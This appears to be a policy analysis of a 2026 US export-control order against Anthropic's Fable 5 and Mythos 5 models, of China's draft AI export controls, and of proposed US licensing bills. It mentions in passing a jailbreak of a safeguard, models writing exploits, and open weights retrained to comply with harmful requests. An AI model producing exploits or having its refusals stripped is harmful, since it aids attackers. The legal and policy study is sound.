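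The government's best argument for applying this section to everyone is diversion. A GRU officer could open an account with a Canadian address and a VPN, and Anthropic would not know. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but says using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person is "without precedent".

The diversion argument is also too broad. The same officer could get around the letter by pretending to be American, since it did not restrict Americans. The section allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", a phrase that does not naturally describe every transfer to every foreigner. If a small chance of a false identity were enough, BIS could use a rule about the military intelligence of about ten countries to control almost any American online service.

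The licensing policy is further evidence that BIS did not write the section for ordinary customers. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and applicants must disclose everything they know about the military-intelligence use. An application to serve a London hospital would have faced a presumption of denial designed for the GRU. Lutnick could still have granted a licence, but two weeks later he instead exempted a list of American organisations from the requirement.

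Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but Commerce does not seem to have completed the process the section requires. Section 744.22 lets BIS skip that process, but only for a much narrower threat. Citing both provisions therefore does not solve either problem.

### Technology, weights and answers

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, while the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. If the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model as technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

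Weights fit the definition of technology best, because anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Even the Harvard Law Review essay, which is sceptical of the order, accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for requiring a licence before Anthropic sent the weights abroad or let foreign employees handle them.

Anthropic could have argued that its foreign engineers in California were allowed to keep working with the weights. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, and weights resemble object code in that a computer uses them but a person cannot read them. The Diffusion Rule counts against this argument because it put weights in the technology part of the control list.

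Under Rozenshtein's theory, some of a model's answers may also be technology. A detailed explanation of how to build an exploit might qualify, but a corrected payroll program would not. The theory has the advantage that an answer clearly reaches the user, so nobody has to decide whether using a model releases the model itself.

But the letter controlled the models and did not mention their answers. A control based on this theory would require a licence for particular answers, and Anthropic could comply by blocking them.

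It is hardest to treat the running model as technology. Programmers can write attack software without Fable, and Anthropic found that eight other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The government could answer that some exploits are beyond all models outside the Mythos class. That may have been true in June, but the letter did not include that claim.

### The exemption for published software

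Another possible defence for Anthropic was that Fable 5, which had been on general release for three days, was published software and therefore outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a "plausible out". The exemption could not have covered Mythos 5, which had gone only to a few vetted organisations.

The defence is weak for Fable too, because software counts as published only if it is free of restrictions on further dissemination. Anthropic let the public use Fable, but nobody outside the company could copy it or pass it on.

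The exemption is more useful as a reply to the government's theory that letting a customer use Fable releases the model to that customer. On that theory, opening Fable to everyone looks a lot like publishing it. The government could answer that customers could not redistribute the model, but it would then come close to admitting that they never received it.

### BIS's earlier position on remote access

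BIS had answered questions about cloud services in three advisory opinions, which are still on its website.

| Opinion | Situation | BIS's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | A provider rents computing power to customers | The service is not subject to the EAR |
| January 2011 | A cloud provider's foreign IT staff can see customers' controlled technology | The provider does not need deemed-export licences for its staff |
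| November 2014 | Customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it | The use is not an export of the program |

The third opinion is closest to the Anthropic case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) was asked about customers who use all of an application's "features and functions in the cloud". The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) understood the answer to mean that providers could give foreign users access even to controlled software without exporting it. A customer who types a question into Fable seems to be in the same position.

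BIS's opinions do not settle the question. Each answers one company about a particular arrangement, and Nixon Peabody (2011), discussing the first, warned that each set of facts had to be considered on its own merits. None of the programs they covered could write an exploit and send it to the user. BIS can also change its position, but Mayer Brown says the industry has relied widely on the opinions, and a short letter to one company was an abrupt way to abandon them.

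The government's main argument for treating access as a release is that access allows distillation. A foreign laboratory that trained its own model on Fable's answers would gain some of the technology without seeing the weights.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. An expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Distillation may be easier than reverse engineering, which would weaken the comparison. Even so, the risk of distillation is a much better reason to limit customers who send millions of questions than to ban a Canadian office worker who sends ten.

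The letter may not have restricted remote use. It required a licence for the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, including deemed exports. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If it did not, Anthropic could have left both models online as long as it kept the weights in the United States and away from foreign staff.

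Lutnick evidently meant the order to cover access. His second letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, permitted trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5 and exempted deemed exports to their foreign employees. That exemption would have been largely pointless if using the model online was not an export. Anthropic also risked criminal penalties if it tested the narrower reading.

Congress has considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. A Senate version, which David McCormick introduced in December 2025, went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed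 the House bill in committee in August 2026, and these trackers show no Senate vote.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and only one chamber has passed this one. BIS's own conduct is at least as informative. When it restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November 2026, it controlled shipments of the chips and did not declare remote use an export.

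### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions Commerce was using. He also doubted that remote use counted as an export, and thought that to justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

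The strongest defence of the order starts with the weights, which are probably technology and therefore subject to the EAR. Foreign military intelligence would want a model that can write exploits. Anthropic could not tell who its users were, and an attacker might do lasting damage before BIS could write a rule. Both provisions allow Commerce to notify a single company.

ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code, gives this argument some further support. It says the government should identify critical technologies and regulate their release to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A government lawyer could argue that Congress did not want control to depend on whether a company sells a copy of its product or rents out access to it. But the statement still refers to a "release", and calls for a "regular and robust process" to identify the technology first.

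Courts are also reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's label, a divided appeals court accepted the national-security grounds for excluding Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. A month earlier, a California district judge had ruled that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). Deference would help Commerce more on whether the models were dangerous than on whether typing a question into a website is an export, which depends on what the law means.

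Even some supporters of licensing think the government needs a new statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour requiring government approval before companies release dangerous models, but they expect courts to insist that Congress authorise such a system. This is partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A single order against two models is a smaller step than a licensing system, but the theory behind it could cover every American AI company with foreign customers.

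### Free speech: code, weights and access

Requiring a licence before someone can speak is a prior restraint. In 1999, Daniel Bernstein persuaded a court of appeals panel that the licensing of his encryption code was a prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion. How well the argument works for an AI model depends on what the government restricts.

Code has the best claim to First Amendment protection, as it did in Bernstein's case. Mark and Scher think the amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model, and they expect courts to be most hostile to a rule that classified AI research. To defend such a rule, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

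Developers have a harder time arguing that the First Amendment protects model weights. A training program produces these billions of numbers, and people don't read them to learn an author's views. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely does not protect weights. A company that published its weights for researchers to study would have a somewhat better argument, but Anthropic kept these weights private.

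Access to a model affects what people can write and read. Someone who drafts a legal brief with a model is using it as a tool for speech, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the resulting text even though the model itself has no speech rights. They would still allow the government to license API access as an "administrative" prior restraint if the procedure had enough safeguards.

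The June order had few safeguards of this kind. It applied "until further notice", and neither the letter nor the provisions it cited required the government to promptly justify the restriction to a judge. If a court had applied the test from Bernstein's case, Commerce would probably have lost.

The court might not have applied that test. Commerce would have argued that it was restricting a tool for attacking computers, whatever ideas people used it to express. American courts generally do not extend First Amendment rights to foreigners abroad, although foreign nationals living in the United States can claim them. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. The free-speech argument was serious but uncertain, and a judge could have avoided deciding it by ruling that remote use was not an export.

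### No standard, notice or hearing

Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter". The order named two products without describing the capability that made them dangerous, the safeguards that would be enough, or what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. It did not mention the jailbreak that officials discussed with reporters. Another developer could not have told from the order whether its own model would be restricted next.

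A private letter is not unlawful just because it is private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies, often before it publishes a wider restriction. ECRA also exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The lack of a comment period is therefore mainly a problem under section 4817, which separately requires one.

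The remaining legal question is due process, the constitutional right that protects a company against losing property without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher think this would rarely be an obstacle to a well-designed approval system, though they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic had a stronger claim than a developer waiting for its first approval, because it already had a product on sale and paying customers. In an emergency the government can often act first and hold a hearing later, but with no hearing at all, the order would have become harder to defend if it had lasted months instead of 18 days.

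The order's vague drafting also raises a problem of fair notice. A company that faces criminal penalties should be able to tell what an order forbids, but lawyers disagreed about whether this one covered ordinary use of the models.

Phillips-Robins also objected to the order's purpose, writing that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Officials had complained publicly about a faulty safeguard and a reckless company, but the letter relied on the threat from foreign military intelligence. A faulty safeguard could be relevant to that threat, since a foreign spy might exploit it, but Commerce did not say so in the letter.

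Commerce had less secretive options. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know where the threshold was. Just Security argues that Commerce should at least publish guidance on the threat and the steps needed to address it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

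Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology start-up, sued the United States in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, said that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

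Legion claimed the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The ECRA claim was probably the strongest, because it raised the questions about remote access and worldwide scope. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act was an obstacle to the claim under that Act. A court can still stop an official who acts without any legal authority, but a complete lack of authority is harder to prove.

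The IEEPA claim is less obvious, since the letter did not cite that law. IEEPA bars the government from using its sanctions powers against "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualified. Section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use that section's powers over technology that IEEPA protects in this way, so the Harvard Law Review essay is not quite right that export control law has no such limit. The limit would therefore apply to section 4817 but not to section 744.22, the letter's other authority. Legion would also have had to address the sanctions rules, which protect materials that already exist, whereas Fable generates its answers on request.

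The government could also have argued that Legion was the wrong plaintiff, since the letter was addressed to Anthropic and did not stop Americans from using Fable. Legion could have answered that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order because Anthropic had no way to tell American users from foreign ones. It could also have argued that the order did cover Legion's Canadian employees, who were foreign persons.

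No judge ruled on any of these points. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. Legion could have tried to continue the case because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, but it had its model back, and a court might well have decided that there was nothing left to order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

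## China's draft controls on models, agents and cyber tools

Four months after the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, China proposed export controls that would leave foreigners free to use its AI models online. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries include large models, agents, and two kinds of cyber tool.

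### The draft catalogue and the registration duty

The catalogue has two parts, according to Georgetown University's translation of the version that preceded the draft, MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances. The restricted part is much longer, and a company needs a licence to export anything in it. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part.

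The proposed bans and licences are not yet in force. The public could comment until 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for the final catalogue. But a duty to register exports took effect at once and lasts until the final catalogue does. According to the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026), a company has to register on the ministry's website before any of these transfers of a listed technology:

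- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, such as a sale of intellectual property
- a licence that lets someone abroad use technology held in China
- a change that puts the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, outside China
- any other transfer that the ministry tells the company to register

The company must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. Unfinished exports must also be registered. For example, a company in Hangzhou that agreed in September to install a listed model on a Dubai bank's servers has to register if it has not finished the job.

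Registration is much lighter than licensing because the announcement does not require the company to wait for approval. Registration also applies to all the listed technologies, including the 14 that the ministries want to ban. As the announcement is worded, a company could still export one of those 14 after registering it, unless another law prohibited it.

The last item on the list works a little like an American "is informed" letter, since the ministry can impose the duty on a company by notice. Nothing on the list resembles a deemed export, so a Canadian engineer who works on a listed model in Beijing does not trigger registration unless the ministry says that it does.

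### Computing, size or rank

The thresholds are in an annex to the announcement. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out those for models and agents. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American Diffusion Rule
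- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and restrict those trained on "important data", a less sensitive class. A model's skill at hacking matters to these tests only as far as it affects the ranking.

Rong applies the tests to four Chinese models.

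| Model | Developer | Test it meets | Weights published? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Top ten (1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |

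Size or rank is enough to decide all four cases, so the computing test may turn out to be the least important of the three. Size is also easier to check than computing, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can count the parameters, while only the developer knows how many operations the training took.

But size is a poor guide to ability. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If a model had 2 trillion parameters, used 50 billion of them for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate. It would meet the size test with 9 per cent of the computing that the first test requires. A developer could also avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, probably with little loss of ability, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the top ten with fewer.

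The ranking test is unusual. It keeps up with the frontier without anyone revising a number, because a model drops out of the top ten when ten others pass it. But Rong does not say whose ranking counts. The choice could decide a case, because two tests can rank the same models differently, as CAISI's did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A leaderboard update could also make a company's model freely exportable or end that status.

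A ranking differs from an incremental threshold because it can cover a model that gives foreign buyers nothing new. If the nine best models in the world were all American and anyone could buy access to them, the tenth, a Chinese one, would still need a licence. The Diffusion Rule was at least meant to exempt closed models no better than the best open one.

### Agents

The entries on agents are more detailed. According to Rong, an agent technology would be restricted if it reached the figures in any one row of this table.

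| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps | 80% accuracy in dividing the task, 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working together | At most twice the time a single agent takes, 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | At least 200 tools made by others | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, 90% success when combining three or more |

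These figures reflect an agent's usefulness to an attacker better than training compute does, because an attacker needs the agent to carry out a long series of steps unaided. They are still fairly low. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step chain in only 12 per cent of attempts (0.9^20), if the steps are independent.

They are also not specific to hacking. An office assistant that books travel and files expenses could meet the planning threshold. Rong expects the entries to affect the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) if those companies move the technology abroad or install it there. An agent that broke into networks with half a dozen good tools would fall far short of the tool threshold, although it might well meet the planning one.

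The percentages mean little without a standard set of tasks, because an agent might choose the right tool 95 times in 100 for simple requests and 70 times in 100 for difficult ones. Rong's account mentions no such tasks, and the announcement does not name a body to run the tests, so for now companies presumably have to assess themselves.

Another entry covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. An agent must meet three conditions to be covered: it plans at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once; it reacts within 200 milliseconds while directing at least 10 units; and it beats 90 per cent of people at standard games. Rong reads this as a control on military technology, but it could also cover the programs that Tencent and NetEase built to play strategy games. The games themselves could still be exported, because the controls do not cover products.

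The outright ban on agents is narrower, applying only to high-performing agents made specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work.

### Malicious code and vulnerability discovery

Two entries deal directly with offensive cyber capability. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists them as AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation (rewriting the code so that security software no longer recognises it), and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The draft would ban exports of the first and require a licence for exports of the second.

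The thresholds for these two are less clear than those for agents. Neither the ministry's public explanation nor Rong's article gives a figure for either. The ministry said only that most of the 40 technologies have specific technical indicators, according to CCTV News' (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Either entry could therefore set an absolute numerical threshold or only describe the technology.

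Treating the two abilities differently makes sense because defenders need to find flaws, but few of them need to produce ransomware in quantity. The Wassenaar entries make a different distinction. They control the systems and know-how for making and running intrusion software, but do not control the finished software. Like them, the Chinese ban applies to the means of making malicious code, but it allows no licences.

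Some defenders need such tools. A company that tests antivirus programs may generate thousands of variants of a known virus to see which ones get through. The ministry's list of exports eligible for easier treatment includes joint research and work on international standards, but not security testing or the reporting of flaws. American officials spent two years negotiating exemptions of that kind into the Wassenaar text. A Chinese researcher who uses AI to find a flaw in a German router could probably still report it, since the entry covers the technology for finding flaws rather than the flaws themselves. However, the ministry's explanation does not make this clear.

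The draft is less clear about general models that can do both jobs. UK AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5. If the ban covered every model able to write malicious code, no Chinese company could export a frontier model in any form. The ministries can hardly intend that, because they promise easy licences for open releases. They probably mean to ban only purpose-built tools. A general model would then need a licence because of its size or rank but would not be banned, however good it was at breaking into networks.

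### Access stays open, deployment does not

The ministry's test for whether a model has been exported is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (谢, 黄, 2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The consequences for a restricted model are these:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers use it through an API, an app or a website | No control |
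| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | No control |
| The Chinese company runs it in its own cloud abroad | Control, but with an automatic licence or similar easing |
| A foreign company runs an unpublished model on its own servers | Licence |
| A foreign company buys the technology | Licence |

China's draft would let a hospital in Jakarta use the best Chinese model remotely without a licence, and would require one only if the hospital wanted an unpublished model on its own machines. Commerce, by contrast, meant the American order to stop foreigners from using the two models at all. On remote use, the draft is close to the older American position in BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud programs and in the Diffusion Rule.

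The Chinese approach avoids the problem that forced Anthropic to shut out everyone, because nobody has to establish a customer's nationality. It also lets providers keep earning foreign revenue. It is a weak defence against cyberattacks, since an attacker in a third country can use the model through its website like anyone else. The provider can still watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, which it could not do once a foreign company held the weights, but that protection depends on the provider's own safeguards, not on export law. The draft also does not address distillation.

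Beijing had considered going further. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the talks had begun in June and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. People in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

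The attention to ownership has a more specific origin in the case of Manus, a start-up that built a popular agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the deal. In August, Manus said it was independent again. Rong thinks the case did much to bring about the new controls. Under the draft, a company like Manus would know before it moved whether its technology was on the list, and the registration duty already covers a change of control to a foreign owner.

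### Publishing the weights

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The downloadable version of Kimi K3 is therefore exempt regardless of the model's size, and an American cloud company can host the published weights without approval from the Chinese government.

The ministry treats the first open release of a restricted model differently from models that are already open. It listed open release among the exports that qualify for automatic licences or similar measures, and said companies could export almost as soon as they had reported. Caixin's (财新网) *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction. Once the catalogue is final, a developer whose new model meets one of the three tests will apparently need a licence before it posts the weights, but should get one without a case-by-case review.

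Officials already seem to count an open release as an export under the interim duty. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article overstates this by calling it an approval, because the announcement requires only registration.

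The rules make it easier to export a model by publishing its weights than by keeping them private, even though publication is the most permanent kind of transfer. Suppose a company has a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters, and a bank in Singapore wants to run it on its own servers. If the company keeps the weights private, it must apply for a licence that the ministry can refuse. If it publishes them, it gets an automatic licence, and the bank can download the model the same day. The bank's competitors can download it too, as can a criminal gang, which can then retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

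The exemption is probably too small a reward to change most companies' plans. A developer that publishes its best weights gives up the fees it could have charged for them, and avoiding an application makes up for little of that loss. The exemption matters more to developers like DeepSeek that publish anyway, and it mostly lets them continue as before.

The arrangement also makes more sense if its main purpose is to stop a foreign company from acquiring Chinese technology that others cannot get. Publication gives no single buyer an advantage, and it spreads the use of Chinese models. But it does not address the danger of misuse, which the ministry gives as a reason for the controls. Even the proposed ban on malicious-code tools would not cover a tool already posted online, because the exclusion for public technology applies to all 23 AI entries. A developer presumably could not use the automatic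 licence to post a new tool, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed.

### Beijing's reasons and outside readings

The ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, and said it has updated the catalogue several times since 2001. It said that AI tools for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain them. It wants AI to remain under human control. According to CCTV News, it also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Xie and Huang add that the ministry will make some exports easier between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

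Those security reasons fit the two cyber entries well, but they explain much less about why the list also restricts AI chip design and know-how for making solar cells. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the trade professor Cui Fan also gave an economic reason, saying that the catalogue keeps China's cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. Rong adds that a control list gives China something to bargain with in talks on AI governance.

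Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) calls the draft China's answer to the American chip controls that began in 2022. The June order may have been a more immediate influence, since the reported talks with Chinese companies started that month, but nobody has shown that one led to the other. Reuters gives Beijing's worry about the abilities of models like Mythos as another motive, and says those abilities led Chinese companies to try to build similar ones.

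In August, before the draft appeared, the China scholar Graham Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. He noted that one of the four points in President Xi's July speech called for open source and the next called for security and controllability. The draft also combines the two, with wide restrictions and generous exceptions.

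*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow of models now but "is making clear that it can". The treatment of open releases supports this reading. If the final catalogue keeps the automatic licence, the ministry will hear about each important model before its weights go online. It could later start reviewing those applications individually without changing the thresholds. Foreign companies that had built products on Chinese models would then keep the versions they had downloaded but might not get the next ones.

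## Proposals for a licensing law and how its threshold could be written

Most thresholds in China's draft are public, but the American one is classified. No US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Three American proposals from 2026 would create a legal power to stop dangerous models: the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate bill drafted by Anthropic, and a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. None is an export control in itself, because each would allow access to be blocked for American users as well as foreign ones.

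### Two bills and an outline

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft in early June, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that in July they introduced part of the draft as a separate bill. That bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains the rules for frontier models and has not become law.

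On 16 October, Politico published a draft of Anthropic's bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) offered what he called "an early outline" of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

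| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; an imminent catastrophic risk for a block | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk for a block | A company at or near the frontier; an "unacceptable risk to the public" for a block |
| Evaluator | Organisations that Commerce licenses | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators inside each company |
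| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The government, for both releases and internal training |
| Review | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | The court decides before any block | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Deadlines | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to build the next |
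| Status | Introduced in the House | Under revision | Outline |

Both bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on that scale would count, but theft from a small company or ordinary espionage probably would not. Export law can restrict a model because of a danger much smaller than a catastrophe.

The waiting period in Amodei's plan limits a company's use of a new model in its own research, so that AI systems do not improve their successors faster than people can check them. It has little to do with cyberattacks, and foreign customers could use the model during that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

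### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in June

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June, when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been above the computing threshold, Commerce could still have acted that day through a provisional order. It would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, unless it explained in writing why the danger was too urgent. The order would also have had to describe what created the risk and what would end the restriction, neither of which the actual letter described.

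Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing, and Commerce would have had 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have had to make a written finding and issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

The bill would have given Anthropic reasons and a timetable, but a court could not have reviewed the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. The real controls lasted 18 days, so they would probably have ended before any judge could consider the evidence.

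The computing threshold is a larger problem. The bill covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it lets Commerce raise that figure but not lower it. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, so Commerce could not have used the bill to block them. As training methods improve, the bill would cover fewer of the models it is meant for. Only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator.

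The FRONTIER Act would also be the only law under which federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to rule out another letter like the one in June, but officials might avoid the clause by citing foreign military intelligence rather than a catastrophe, as Lutnick's letter did. They could also restrict a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which the clause does not protect.

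The bill is unclear about foreign availability. Help with a cyber weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available". Another clause excludes information that is available elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". If a Chinese open-weight model could write the same exploit, a developer would cite the first clause to argue that the help doesn't count, and Commerce would cite the second to argue that it does.

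### Too weak, or written for the incumbents

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This is a strong criticism because the company being evaluated would choose and pay the evaluators whose findings Commerce would rely on.

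The advocates also think the draft makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking the model but does not mention the harm from leaving it available. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a model down before arguing its case.

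Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. That is a reasonable concern after June, and courts can issue emergency orders quickly. The burden of proof is a bigger weakness in the bill than the use of a court. Cimino also said that the bill would leave export controls in place. If so, it might not protect Anthropic from what happened in June, because an official would be tempted to send a letter instead of having to persuade a judge.

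Amodei's plan answers much of this criticism. It would use licensed evaluators, let the government block training as well as releases, and leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But the forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that an administrative process can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still supports the power to block, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products.

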